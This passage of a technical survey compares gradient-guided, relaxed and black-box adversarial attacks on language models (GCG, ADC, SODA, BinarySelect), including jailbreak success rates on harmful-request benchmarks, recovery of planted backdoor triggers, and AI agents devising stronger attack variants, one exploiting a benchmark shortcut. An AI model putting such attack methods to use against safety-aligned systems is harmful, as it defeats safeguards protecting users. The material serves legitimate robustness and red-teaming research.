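Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the score for image models is typically above 0.90. They prove that GCG's top-ranked token is the best possible swap when the loss is linear, and standard image attacks are optimal under a similar assumption. They attribute the difference to distance, since an image attack moves within a small region and a token swap may not.

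These poor scores are weak evidence about the top of the list, which is the only part GCG uses. Two random orders of 32,000 tokens share about 1% of their top 320 and half of their top 16,000, so random order would score close to 0 if the score gave most of its weight to the top. It scores 0.50, as it would if every depth counted equally, in which case the first few hundred tokens barely affect the result.

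With equal weights, a ranking that put the best 256 of 32,000 tokens in perfect order and shuffled the rest would score only about 0.53. A ranking that perfectly ordered just the best 30 would score 0.506, the same as the gradient on Llama-2. Llama-3 has a larger vocabulary, so a perfect top 256 would score 0.511, which is less than the gradient's actual score. The measurements therefore rule out a good ranking of the whole vocabulary but not a useful shortlist. The scores would be the same if the gradient's ranking were weakly correlated with the true one throughout the list and no more accurate at the top.

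Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, looked more closely at the top-ranked tokens by gradient. They wanted to interpret a model by finding text that strongly activates a *latent*, a learned direction in the model's internal activations. For each of 50 latents from the language model Gemma 2 2B, they replayed the best and worst of six GCG runs, drew 64 new candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, and checked which candidates increased the activation.

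The improving swaps were spread almost evenly over those 1,024 ranks, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. But swaps in the best ranks tended to help more when they did help, and accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. GCG adopts only the best candidate it tests, so a shortlist with a few very good swaps is more useful to it than one with many slightly good ones.

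The even spread also covers only a small part of the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so even rank 1,024 is in the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens with better gradient ranks. The gradient seems to separate promising tokens from the rest but to give little help ordering the promising ones. This is a reason to sample from a long list, as GCG does, instead of always testing the top few tokens.

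They also drew 64 candidates from the tokens that Gemma predicted as likely to come next. Many of the improvements came from tokens with the best gradient ranks, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked near the very bottom. The gradient apparently undervalues these tokens systematically, so a search that tests only the shortlist would miss them. *ADAPT* therefore draws half its swaps from the gradient and half from the model's predictions. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 latents, but it also starts from a beam search, which may explain part of the improvement.

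### Gradient-guided and random swaps compared

A ranking is only a means to a successful attack, and Wang and colleagues also ran the attacks. They compared GCG with a similar search that picks tokens at random, on 200 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Search | Success on Llama-3 8B | Success on Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500 iterations | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| Random, 1,000 iterations | 47.0% | 37.5% |
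| Gradient-guided, 500 iterations | 44.5% | 53.5% |
| Gradient-guided, 1,000 iterations | 59.0% | 63.5% |

With the same number of iterations, the gradient helps, and on Llama-2 it nearly doubles the success rate after 500 iterations. But a gradient-guided iteration took 85% longer than a random one, so 500 of them took as long as about 925 random ones. The fairer comparison is with 1,000 random iterations, which gives random search slightly more time. In that comparison, random search leads by 2.5 percentage points on Llama-3, but this is a difference of five requests out of 200 and could easily be chance. On Llama-2, gradient-guided search still leads by 16 percentage points.

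Wang and colleagues conclude that token gradients offer only a marginal improvement over random selection. This fits their ranking scores and the Llama-3 result but is hard to reconcile with the Llama-2 result. On Mistral and Vicuna, both searches succeeded on at least 98.5% of requests within 500 iterations, so we can't tell from those models which search is better.

The gradient may not explain the whole gap on Llama-2. Wang and colleagues describe their random search as fixing one position and testing random tokens there, while GCG spreads its tests over the whole string. Zou and colleagues found that this difference alone had a large effect when they compared GCG with AutoPrompt. A random search that also spread its tests might do better.

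### How a weak ranking can help

Testing many candidates can turn a small advantage in the ranking into a large one in the attack. If a share q of the swaps on offer would lower the loss, and the attacker tests 512 of them independently, the chance of finding at least one improvement is

1 − (1 − q)^512.

| Share of swaps that improve | Chance of at least one improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% |
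| 0.2% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 1% | 99% |

A gradient can speed up an attack even when it ranks swaps poorly. Suppose 0.1% of all swaps improve the string, and the gradient produces a shortlist on which 0.2% do. This shortlist could match the true ranking little better than a random list would. But an attack that tries 512 swaps per step would make progress on 64% of its steps if it drew them from the shortlist, compared with 40% if it drew them from all swaps.

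The gradient's extra running time also matters. If a random iteration takes 1/1.85 as long, random search can test about 947 candidates while the gradient-guided search tests 512. If each random candidate has a 0.1% chance of being an improvement, random search has a 61% chance of finding one, close to the 64% from the better shortlist. At these running times, the gradient must nearly double the share of improving swaps to match random search. That could explain why using the gradient gains nothing on one model and a lot on another.

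The benefit also disappears when good swaps are plentiful. Raising their share from 1% to 2% increases the chance by less than one percentage point. Gradients should therefore matter most against models that are hard to attack, and late in a run, when few swaps still help. The near-perfect results of both searches on Mistral and Vicuna are consistent with this.

These calculations count an improvement of any size as a hit. If using the gradient also leads to larger improvements, as it did in *ADAPT*, the gradient can be worth computing even if it doesn't double the number of hits.

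### Changing the backward pass

If the flip estimate were exact, the attacker would need to test only one candidate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) start from this point in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* and try to make the gradient more useful by changing how the attack computes it. They do not change the model, and they still choose among candidates by true loss.

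Their first change concerns the blocks that make up a transformer. Each block adds the output of a module R, such as an attention layer, to its own input z:

next z = z + R(z).

The gradient that comes back through a block therefore has two parts, one from the direct connection that carries z forward and one from the module. Li and colleagues found that in most blocks the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions and so partly cancelled. When they halved the module's part at every block, the share of attacks that made Llama-2-7B-Chat output the exact target string rose from 54% to 72%. When they reduced the direct connection's part instead, the share fell to zero.

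To see why, they ran the model on a string with one token changed, recorded the activations, and inserted them into a run on the original string, one branch of one block at a time. Replacing the activation on the direct connection changed the loss much more than replacing the module's output. The effect of a swap seems to pass mainly through the direct connections, so a gradient that favours them may better predict the effect of large changes, even though it is no longer the correct gradient for small ones.

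The second change replaces the gradient at one token's activation in a middle layer with the difference between that activation for the starting string and for the current string, scaled to the gradient's length. This difference points back towards higher loss, as the gradient should, but reflects a change the attack has already made with real tokens. Replacing the gradient for a whole layer at once made the attack worse, with 44% exact matches. For many individual tokens, however, movement along the new direction correlated with the loss better than movement along the gradient did. Replacing the gradient at a single token raised the match rate from 54% to 70%, and adding the first change raised it to 87%.

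These attacks tested far fewer candidates than standard GCG, 20 per step on the Llama and Mistral models and 160 on Phi3-Mini. The table gives the share of exact matches on 100 requests, with the running time per attack:

| Model | GCG, 512 candidates | GCG, fewer candidates | Both changes, fewer candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60%, 85 min | 54%, 3 min | 87%, 3 min |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58%, 170 min | 37%, 6 min | 62%, 6 min |
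| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95%, 85 min | 73%, 3 min | 94%, 3 min |
| Phi3-Mini | 70%, 50 min | 60%, 17 min | 81%, 17 min |

On all four models, the altered gradient did about as well as the ordinary gradient with 512 candidates, or better, and on three of them it took about 4% of the time. This is strong evidence that using the ordinary gradient wastes many tests, but it is indirect evidence about the ranking, because Li and colleagues measured how well the attacks worked, not how closely the new estimates matched the true effects of swaps.

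### Ranking by direction first

Xu and colleagues use the ordinary gradient but change how the attack scores tokens. At each position, they first select the k tokens whose moves are best aligned with the downhill direction, regardless of distance. They then sample from these, favouring tokens with a larger predicted decrease. In the earlier two-token example, the first step would rank the nearby token, with a cosine of 0.9, ahead of the distant one, with a cosine of 0.3.

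In a comparison that left out the attack's other improvements, the new rule raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. Sampling the same way without the direction filter left success at 55%, so the filter appears to have caused the gain. The evidence is thin, because the success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a test on about 20 requests. With that many requests, the gain would be two extra successes.

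The rule also solves only part of the problem with distance. Once a token passes the filter, a longer move gives it a better score, and the possible error grows with the square of the move's length. A token at a distance of 4 with a cosine of 0.85 would pass the filter easily and have a predicted decrease of 3.4. With K at 0.5, the error in that prediction could be as large as 4, so the swap might still raise the loss.

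### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek and colleagues found that replacing GCG's backward pass with a linear prediction hardly changed its success rate on HarmBench. Results were similar on JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-3B, GCG succeeded on 69% of requests with the predicted gradient and 60% with the exact one. With either gradient, it succeeded on 21% on Llama-2-7B and on none on Qwen3-4B. Where the attacks worked at all, prediction produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. The gain comes from speed, since nothing suggests that the predicted gradient ranks swaps better.

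The same paper shows how much GCG relies on its exact tests. Ciosek and colleagues also used predicted gradients in attacks that change the embeddings directly, without having to end at real tokens. These attacks follow the gradient and don't compare candidates by their true loss. With ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, their success rate fell from 72.1% with the exact gradient to 18.7% with the predicted one. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that errors build up from step to step. Approximation errors can badly weaken an attack that follows the gradient but do almost no harm to one like GCG, which uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates.

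The attacker needs exact gradients to train the predictor, and has to train it again for a different model, objective or kind of prompt. For one of the embedding attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, training took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the attacker would have to attack between 1,280 and 2,113 inputs before the faster steps saved as much time as training took.

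## Comparisons at equal compute with full access to the model

With white-box access and equal compute, neither GCG nor a relaxed attack is better in general. GCG uses nearly all its compute to test swaps, while a relaxed attack uses its compute to take more gradient steps. In the largest comparison so far, GCG and the two best relaxations perform almost equally well, and tuning changes the results more than the choice of approach does.

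### Counting operations

A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token for a forward pass, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *Claudini* counts a backward pass as 4N. A GCG step with 512 candidates therefore takes 6N for the gradient, which needs one forward and one backward pass, and 512 × 2N = 1,024N to test the candidates, or 1,030N in total. A relaxation step needs only the gradient, so an attacker can make about 170 relaxation steps with the compute of one GCG step.

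The exact ratio depends on the accounting. In training, a backward pass computes gradients for the model's activations and for its weights, at about 2N each. An attacker doesn't need the gradients for the weights. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, therefore count only 2N for a backward pass of this kind. On the other hand, PGD on the simplex and ADC also test the rounded string at each step, which adds another 2N. The table shows how many relaxation steps cost the same as one GCG step:

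| Relaxation step | Backward pass at 4N | Backward pass at 2N |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 172 | 257 |
| Gradient and a test of the rounded string | 129 | 171 |

Measured speeds are in the same range as these counts predict. When Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with 256 candidates, PGD completed about 94 steps in the time GCG took for one, compared with a predicted 65 or 86.

### From operations to running time

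*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for counting operations because this puts gradient steps, queries and calls to a helper model on one scale. Operations also convert into time, energy or money through a factor that depends on the hardware. But the factor may differ between two attacks, in which case their ranking may change. He et al. found a way to train robust models with fewer operations. On Pythia-1.4B, operations and running time both fell by about 32%. On Qwen2.5-3B, their estimates imply a 41% cut in operations, but running time fell by only 12.7%. They attribute the gap to fixed overhead, such as launching computations on the graphics processor and moving data in memory.

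An attacker who tests fewer candidates uses a larger share of the compute on gradients. With 20 candidates, as in some of Li and colleagues' attacks, the gradient accounts for 6N of 46N operations, or 13%, compared with 0.6% with 512 candidates. Its share of the running time can be larger still, because a graphics processor can test the 20 candidates in parallel, while the backward pass has to wait for a forward pass to finish. In the earlier comparison with random swaps, using the gradient made each iteration 85% longer. If running time were proportional to the number of operations, an increase that large would mean that each iteration tested only three or four candidates.

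### Thirty-three methods on random targets

*Claudini* reports the broadest test at equal compute, with 33 published attacks as baselines. Each attack has to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The attack controls 15 input tokens, with no other text in the prompt, and may use up to 10^17 operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is enough for about 555 GCG steps or 95,000 relaxation steps from a single starting point.

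The scores are token-forcing losses on targets not used for tuning, averaged over five models. They appear to be averages per target token, since a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary would score 10.4 per token but 104 in total for a ten-token target. If so, a score of 4.43 means that the model assigns a typical target token a probability of about 1.2%.

| Attack | Approach | Mean loss |
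|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | Gradient-guided | 3.23 |
| TAO-Attack | Gradient-guided | 3.26 |
| GCG | Gradient-guided | 4.43 |
| PGD on the simplex | Relaxation | 4.44 |
| ADC | Relaxation | 4.47 |
| ARCA | Gradient-guided | 7.11 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient-guided | 9.24 |
| Four attacks without gradients | Model evaluations alone | 10.51 to 15.73 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Relaxation | 11.21 |

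The gap of 0.04 between GCG, PGD and ADC is negligible, because GCG's loss on a single model has a standard deviation of between 1.1 and 1.9. Losses vary much more within each approach, from 3.23 to about 16 for gradient-guided attacks and from 4.44 to 17.77 for relaxations. Comparing only GCG with GBDA would therefore make relaxation look hopeless, while comparing only ADC with AutoPrompt would suggest the opposite. On Llama-2-7B, GBDA and PEZ ended with losses of 12.15 and 10.86, which is worse than if the model had guessed uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

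The best untuned attack, I-GCG-LSGM, is GCG with the change by Li and colleagues that gives the direct connections more weight in the backward pass. TAO-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, ranks tokens by direction before distance. Xu and colleagues ran only a very small test of that rule, so the attack's strong result here is useful support for it, especially since the benchmark removed the attack's other improvements. However, TAO-Attack tests 256 candidates per step by default, so it can take about twice as many steps as GCG with the same compute.

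The poor results without gradients are harder to reconcile with the finding that gradients rank swaps barely better than chance. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the budget allows about 286,000 forward passes. GCG uses about 284,000 of them to test candidates, so it tries almost as many strings as a gradient-free attack, yet its loss is less than half as high. This suggests that the gradient-based shortlist helps a lot when good swaps are rare, as they probably are for a random target. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the four gradient-free attacks also search differently from GCG. GCG with random shortlists would be a better comparison, but it isn't among the 33 attacks.

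The tie between GCG and the best relaxations hides large differences between models:

| Model | GCG | PGD on the simplex | ADC | I-GCG-LSGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 2.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 3.41 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 4.05 |

PGD stays within about 1 of GCG on every model. ADC ranges from 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, the best result of any attack on that model, to 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B. ADC beats GCG on three models and loses on two, so a study of only one or two of these models could have found either attack to be better.

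### Tuning

All these results use settings close to the published ones. *Claudini* also tuned 25 of the attacks with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, giving each attack 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B. The 12 attacks that did best after tuning then ran on all five models. Three of them show how much the effect varied:

| Attack | Mean loss before tuning | Mean loss after tuning |
|---|---|---|
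| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Tuning on Qwen alone improved GCG on all five models. For ADC, tuning lowered the loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models, including from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B. A likely reason is that GCG uses only the order of the gradients to build its shortlist, so differences in gradient size between models don't affect it. In ADC, the size of the gradient determines how far the weights move, so a step size that suits one model can be far too large or small for another.

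But relaxation produced the lowest losses in the study. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and tested about 100 attack variants, first against Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B and finally Gemma-7B. Its two best variants both reached a mean loss of 1.85, well below that of tuned I-GCG. Both build on ADC and add a mild form of I-GCG-LSGM's change to the backward pass. Another agent, running Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination independently, though it had access to the same library of attacks.

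One of the changes shows how easily a relaxation's settings interact. ADC runs from several starting points at once and averages their losses. With six starting points, each receives only a sixth of its own gradient, so adding starting points shrinks the steps. Summing the losses instead lets the attacker choose the number of starting points and the step size separately.

These variants also did well on Llama-3-8B, which the agent never used during development. One reached a loss of 0.40, compared with 2.01 for tuned I-GCG. On Llama-2-7B, however, the two best variants had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, worse than tuned GCG's 3.05. The agent had run 44 of its experiments against Llama-2-7B, so a lack of development on that model doesn't explain the result.

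The comparison between 1.85 and 2.51 also doesn't separate the effect of relaxation from the effort spent improving the attack. Optuna could adjust only an attack's settings, while the agent could rewrite the algorithm, and after a few early attempts it put most of its work into ADC. We don't know how much the same effort would have improved GCG. Many of the agent's changes to ADC also performed very badly. The first successful version reached a loss of 0.54 on Qwen after some adjustment, while versions with a different sparsity rule, a different step rule or a straight-through gradient reached losses between 10.65 and 12.13, though the agent didn't tune those.

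### What the random-target task leaves out

With random targets, an attack can't rely on phrases the model already tends to produce, but it also loses some of what it was designed to exploit. Many of the original methods use a judge to score the model's answers, a penalty for unnatural text or extra weight on the first target token, and *Claudini* removed these. In PGD, the first target token originally had five times the weight of the others, and *Claudini* weighted them all equally. PGD's tie with GCG therefore doesn't refute Geisler and colleagues, who found PGD much more efficient at getting harmful requests answered. Requiring all ten target tokens also leaves out an easier goal, since an attacker may need only the first few words of an answer and can let the model continue.

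Mean loss also doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. An attack that forces half its targets and fails badly on the rest can have a worse mean loss than one that gets moderately close every time but never succeeds. Even a mean loss of 1.85 corresponds to a probability of only about 16% for a typical target token, so most of these attacks are far from forcing the whole sequence.

### Recovering the exact input

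Relaxation has a much clearer lead when the attacker knows more about the output. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) try to recover a model's exact input text from its output. In their easier setting, the attacker has all the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) for one output token. In the harder setting, the attacker has only 25 tokens of output text.

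The SODA attack keeps a score for every token at every position and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. It updates the scores with Adam, an optimiser that sets its step sizes from running averages of past gradients. After each step, it multiplies every score by 0.9. It clears Adam's averages every 50 steps and restarts from random scores every 1,500 steps.

The main test uses TinyStories-33M, a small language model trained on children's stories, with 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens. SODA can take up to 100,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues gave GCG 700 steps with 700 candidates each so that the two methods' longest runs would take about the same time. By the operation counts above, GCG gets about 23% more compute, so SODA has no compute advantage.

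| Attack | Exact recovery from logits | Exact recovery from text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

PIA, an earlier attack, optimises free embeddings and then tries token swaps. Its second stage works from left to right and requires a single best answer, which is probably why it never succeeded from text.

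With logits, the loss compares more than 50,000 numbers. Every part of the input affects them, and in these tests no wrong input matched them all. With text alone, the loss is zero whenever the model's most likely token at each step is the right one, and many inputs can achieve that. Skapars and colleagues checked how often this led SODA to a wrong answer on inputs of up to three tokens. With one output token, 98.2% of the inputs it reported were wrong, but with 25 output tokens only 15% were. SODA recovered just 14.8% of these short inputs in 1,000 steps from 25 tokens of text, so in most of its failures the search found no matching input.

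An attacker who only wants a particular output doesn't need to find the original input, so the text-only test is closer to token forcing. On that test, SODA's lead shrinks to about two percentage points, which is still larger than the margins of error.

It would be easy to credit SODA's result with logits to relaxation, but removing its parts one at a time gives a different picture:

| Version | Exact recovery from logits |
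|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual bias correction | 45.5% |
| Without clearing Adam's averages | 44.2% |
| Without shrinking the scores | 20.0% |
| Relaxation with none of the three changes | 23.4% |
| Free embeddings with none of the three changes | 24.6% |

Weights over tokens do no better than free embeddings until the attack adds the other changes. Of these, shrinking the scores matters most. After ten steps, 35% of an old score remains, so a token that scored well early in the run does not keep a high score unless later gradients also raise it. Shrinking the scores may counteract the problem Hu and colleagues found with softmax, where a token whose weight has fallen close to zero can hardly recover.

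Bias correction normally compensates for Adam's averages starting at zero. Without it, a steady gradient under SODA's settings produces steps 1.4 to 3 times the usual size throughout each 50-step cycle. Clearing the averages repeats these larger steps, which helps the search leave a poor solution.

The same remedies might help GCG. The version that Skapars and colleagues tested accepts only swaps that improve the loss, and its listing includes no restarts, whereas SODA can restart 66 times. GCG also got 29.1% of individual tokens right, compared with 17.7% for PEZ, although PEZ recovered more complete inputs. This would make sense if GCG often came close and then got stuck. But the lack of restarts can't explain all of GCG's shortfall, because the search over free embeddings has none either and recovered twice as many inputs.

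All these comparisons use one very small model. SODA was also tested on larger models, where its average recovery rate was 61% on GPT-2-XL and 43% on Qwen-2.5-3B, but Skapars and colleagues didn't run GCG on either. Input length limits SODA more than model size does. On Qwen-2.5-3B, it recovered 93.8% of three-token inputs but only 2.9% of seven-token inputs.

### Attacks that never need rounding

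A developer who attacks a model to train it doesn't need the attack to be text that someone could type. A study by He and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training on a film-review classifier. R2D2 trains on a pool of attacks made of real tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses gradients to change the model's internal activations and trains on the result, so its attacks have no rounding gap.

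On Llama-3.1-8B, R2D2 used 22 times as many operations per training step as LAT, yet GCG succeeded on 58% of reviews after R2D2, compared with 2% after LAT. On Qwen-2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B, R2D2 used five to six times as many operations as LAT, and GCG succeeded on 35% and 19% of reviews after R2D2, compared with 10% and 14% after LAT. He and colleagues point out that R2D2 might improve with more rounds of training, but that would take even more compute. For adversarial training, continuous attacks look clearly better, even when the trained model is then tested against an attack that swaps tokens.

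### Tests with a known solution

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may have searched badly. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* when they tried to make the chat model Vicuna produce toxic words. With 30 tokens under the attacker's control, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. These results alone would have made Vicuna's safety training look effective.

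To find out, they built tests that a good enough search was certain to pass:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia that almost always leads GPT-2 to the same next token.
2. Put many different token strings in front of it, trying every possible string if there are few enough and a million random ones otherwise.
3. Record the rarest output that any of the strings produces.
4. Ask the attack to find a string that produces this output. Any string will do, including one that the brute-force search missed.

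The tests gave the attacker between 2 and 20 tokens and used outputs with a probability of about one in a million. Carlini and colleagues also tried giving the attacks more tokens than the known solution needed:

| Tokens the attack may use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

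These numbers don't compare the attacks at equal compute, and brute force scores 100% by design. If one string in a million works, random guessing reaches ARCA's 11.1% after about 118,000 attempts. Even an attack that scores well might miss solutions too rare for brute force to find, though a low score does show that an attack is weak.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack on text would break models like Vicuna. GCG appeared the following month and made a Vicuna model output exact strings 88% of the time. The tasks differ, but the earlier attacks clearly failed more because ARCA and GBDA were weak than because the model was robust.

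The pass rate on such tests also indicates how strongly a failed attack suggests that no solution exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a harmful input exists. A failed attack should lower that only to 47% if the attack finds 11.1% of the solutions that exist, but to 9% if it finds 90% of them. These figures assume that the solutions in the test are about as hard to find as the harmful input would be.

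Skapars and colleagues use SODA in this way to check whether a model could have produced an output that someone attributes to it. When given the logits, SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. They conclude that a failed search lets them be 90% confident that no four-token input produced the output. That is roughly right if, before the search, such an input was as likely as not to have produced it. If other evidence had already made a four-token input 90% likely, a failed search would only lower that probability to 47%.

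The random-target benchmark is a later test of the same kind. The input has room for the ten target tokens and five more, so the attacker can write out the target and get the model to repeat it. An agent running GPT-5.5 found this shortcut and started its search from the target, which reduced the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.04. *Claudini* excludes the shortcut from its main comparison because it isn't a better search algorithm. But the low loss shows that good solutions exist, so GCG's loss of 7.62 on the same model reflects a failure of the search.

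Other researchers plant the solution themselves by training a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, called a trigger. They then test whether an attack can find the phrase. SODA recovered six such triggers from a model with 1.4 billion parameters in under 1,000 steps each, but Skapars and colleagues don't report how many it missed. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a discrete search recovered triggers far better than the other methods tested, especially when the trigger was three tokens long instead of one. That search also uses its own objective, so its success can't be credited to discrete search alone.

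*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites research in which patterns other than the planted trigger set off the same behaviour. It also cites methods of planting a trigger that make it harder to find with gradients without weakening it much. An attack can therefore succeed without recovering the planted trigger, or fail completely even though that trigger still works. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a contest in which triggers of up to ten tokens are hidden in models that write code. The contest deals with this problem by scoring each answer both on its similarity to the planted trigger and on how reliably it produces the malicious code.

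## What success costs in queries

In a black-box attack, the attacker can learn about the model only by querying it. Each query takes time and may cost money, and the system's owner may limit how many a user can send. A success rate means little without a query count, because most searches succeed more often if they run longer.

### The same rules for every search

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a new search method often also changed the rules for which substitutes were allowed. Yoo and colleagues cite TextFooler, whose creators compared it with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues even though the two attacks used different filters to preserve a sentence's meaning. Any search succeeds more often under looser rules, so such comparisons can't show which search is better.

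Yoo and colleagues therefore ran every search under the same rules. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and on MR, a collection of short film reviews, and BERT alone on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took substitutes from three sources: neighbouring words in a table of embeddings, the synonym database WordNet, and HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. This gave 15 settings. The table shows BERT on Yelp with the embedding-based substitutes, and its last column compares each search with the one above it:

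| Search | Success | Queries per successful attack | Extra queries per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | 33.2% | 187 | |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 99 |
| Beam of width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 1,480 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 3,274 |

At ten queries per second, the average successful attack takes 19 seconds with importance ranking and 34 minutes with particle swarm. Beam search gets most of its advantage over greedy search with a width of only 4, which succeeds on 42.0% of texts at 2,857 queries. The genetic algorithm succeeds on 37.6% of texts at 5,098 queries, while greedy search succeeds on more texts with fewer queries.

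Each extra success takes even more queries than the last column suggests, because a slower search also uses more queries on the texts that a faster one could have handled. Over 1,000 reviews, the successful attacks took about 62,000 queries in total with importance ranking and 320,000 with greedy search. Greedy search fooled BERT on 63 more reviews, so each additional review took about 4,100 queries. The same calculation gives about 64,000 for going from greedy to beam search and 160,000 for going from beam search to particle swarm. An attacker could avoid many of these queries by running importance ranking first and using slower searches only on the texts where it fails.

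These totals leave out failed attacks, which can take the most queries because the search runs to its limit. If each failure took 300 queries, importance ranking would need about 790 queries per success, since it fails twice for every success.

The slower searches also change fewer words. On the Yelp reviews where every search fooled BERT, importance ranking changed 6.5% of the words, greedy search 3.4% and beam search 3.2%.

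### Text length and word order

The best choice depends on the length of the text. Importance ranking masks every word before trying any substitutes, which saves queries on a long review but may not on a short sentence. On SNLI, with BERT and the embedding-based substitutes, importance ranking succeeded on 19.3% of texts at 22 queries, while greedy search succeeded on 19.8% at only 7. On MR, with substitutes from HowNet, importance ranking used fewer queries but succeeded much less often, reaching 53.6% at 58 queries. Greedy search reached 78.6% at 214, using about six extra queries for each additional percentage point.

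On Yelp and MR, importance ranking has the highest success rate when the attacker can send few queries, but greedy and beam search overtake it as the query limit rises. Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. The argument for particle swarm on shorter texts looks weak, because it used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search on average, excluding one outlier, for a success rate only 1.2% higher.

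They also tested whether gradients help choose which words to attack first. One version visited the words in order of the length of the gradient at each word, and another visited them in random order. Both then chose substitutes by querying the model. On Yelp with BERT and the embedding-based substitutes, gradient order succeeded on 33.2% of texts and random order on 29.9%. But in eight of the 15 settings, gradient order was at most one percentage point better than random order, or no better. On SNLI with HowNet, gradient order succeeded on 68.4% of texts and random order on 82.6%.

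This is a limited test of gradients because it uses only their length, which measures how sensitive the loss is to moving a word's embedding in the worst direction. The permitted substitutes may all lie in other directions, and the flip estimate would take them into account. The result still counts against using gradients only to find important words, especially since masking each word, which needs no gradient, did at least as well as gradient order in 12 of the 15 settings.

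### Finding important words by elimination

On a long text, masking words one at a time can use most of an attack's queries. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) uses a binary search instead. The attack removes each half of the text in turn, continues in the half whose removal lowers the model's confidence more, and repeats until one word remains. For a 256-word text, this takes 16 queries (two in each of 8 rounds), compared with 256 for masking every word.

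The saving on a whole attack is much smaller, and there may be none. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) compared the two methods on IMDB film reviews. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, BinarySelect used 484 queries per success and importance ranking used 425. This is probably partly because importance ranking orders all the words at once, while BinarySelect has to search again for each new word. BinarySelect also seems to choose less useful words, since it changed 9% of the text, compared with 7% for importance ranking.

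Belde and colleagues therefore combine the two. Their best method splits the text into sentences, finds the most influential one, and then masks words one at a time once the remaining segment is short enough. On DistilBERT, this took 362 queries with almost no loss of success. That is about a quarter fewer queries than BinarySelect, which is the reduction they report, and 15% fewer than importance ranking. On Llama 3, the sentence-based versions took 436 to 459 queries, compared with 430 for importance ranking.

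### Bayesian optimisation

Importance ranking makes no further use of its masking queries once it has ranked the words. Bayesian optimisation uses the result of every query to predict the results of others. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, adapted it to text and proteins. Their attack needs the model's scores and works as follows:

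1. Divide the text into blocks of consecutive words. Delete each block in turn, and start with the one whose deletion changes the score most.
2. Fit a statistical model to the scores of the texts queried so far. For any untested text, it gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Consider texts that differ from the best one so far by a single swap in the current block. Choose a varied batch of those that look most worth testing.
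4. Query the attacked model on the batch, add the scores to the history and refit the statistical model. Continue until the label changes or the block's query limit runs out, then move to the next block.
5. After a success, use the same procedure to look for a successful text with fewer changed words.

The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar texts have similar scores. Apart from a constant factor, the similarity of two texts is the product of

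exp(−1/βᵢ)

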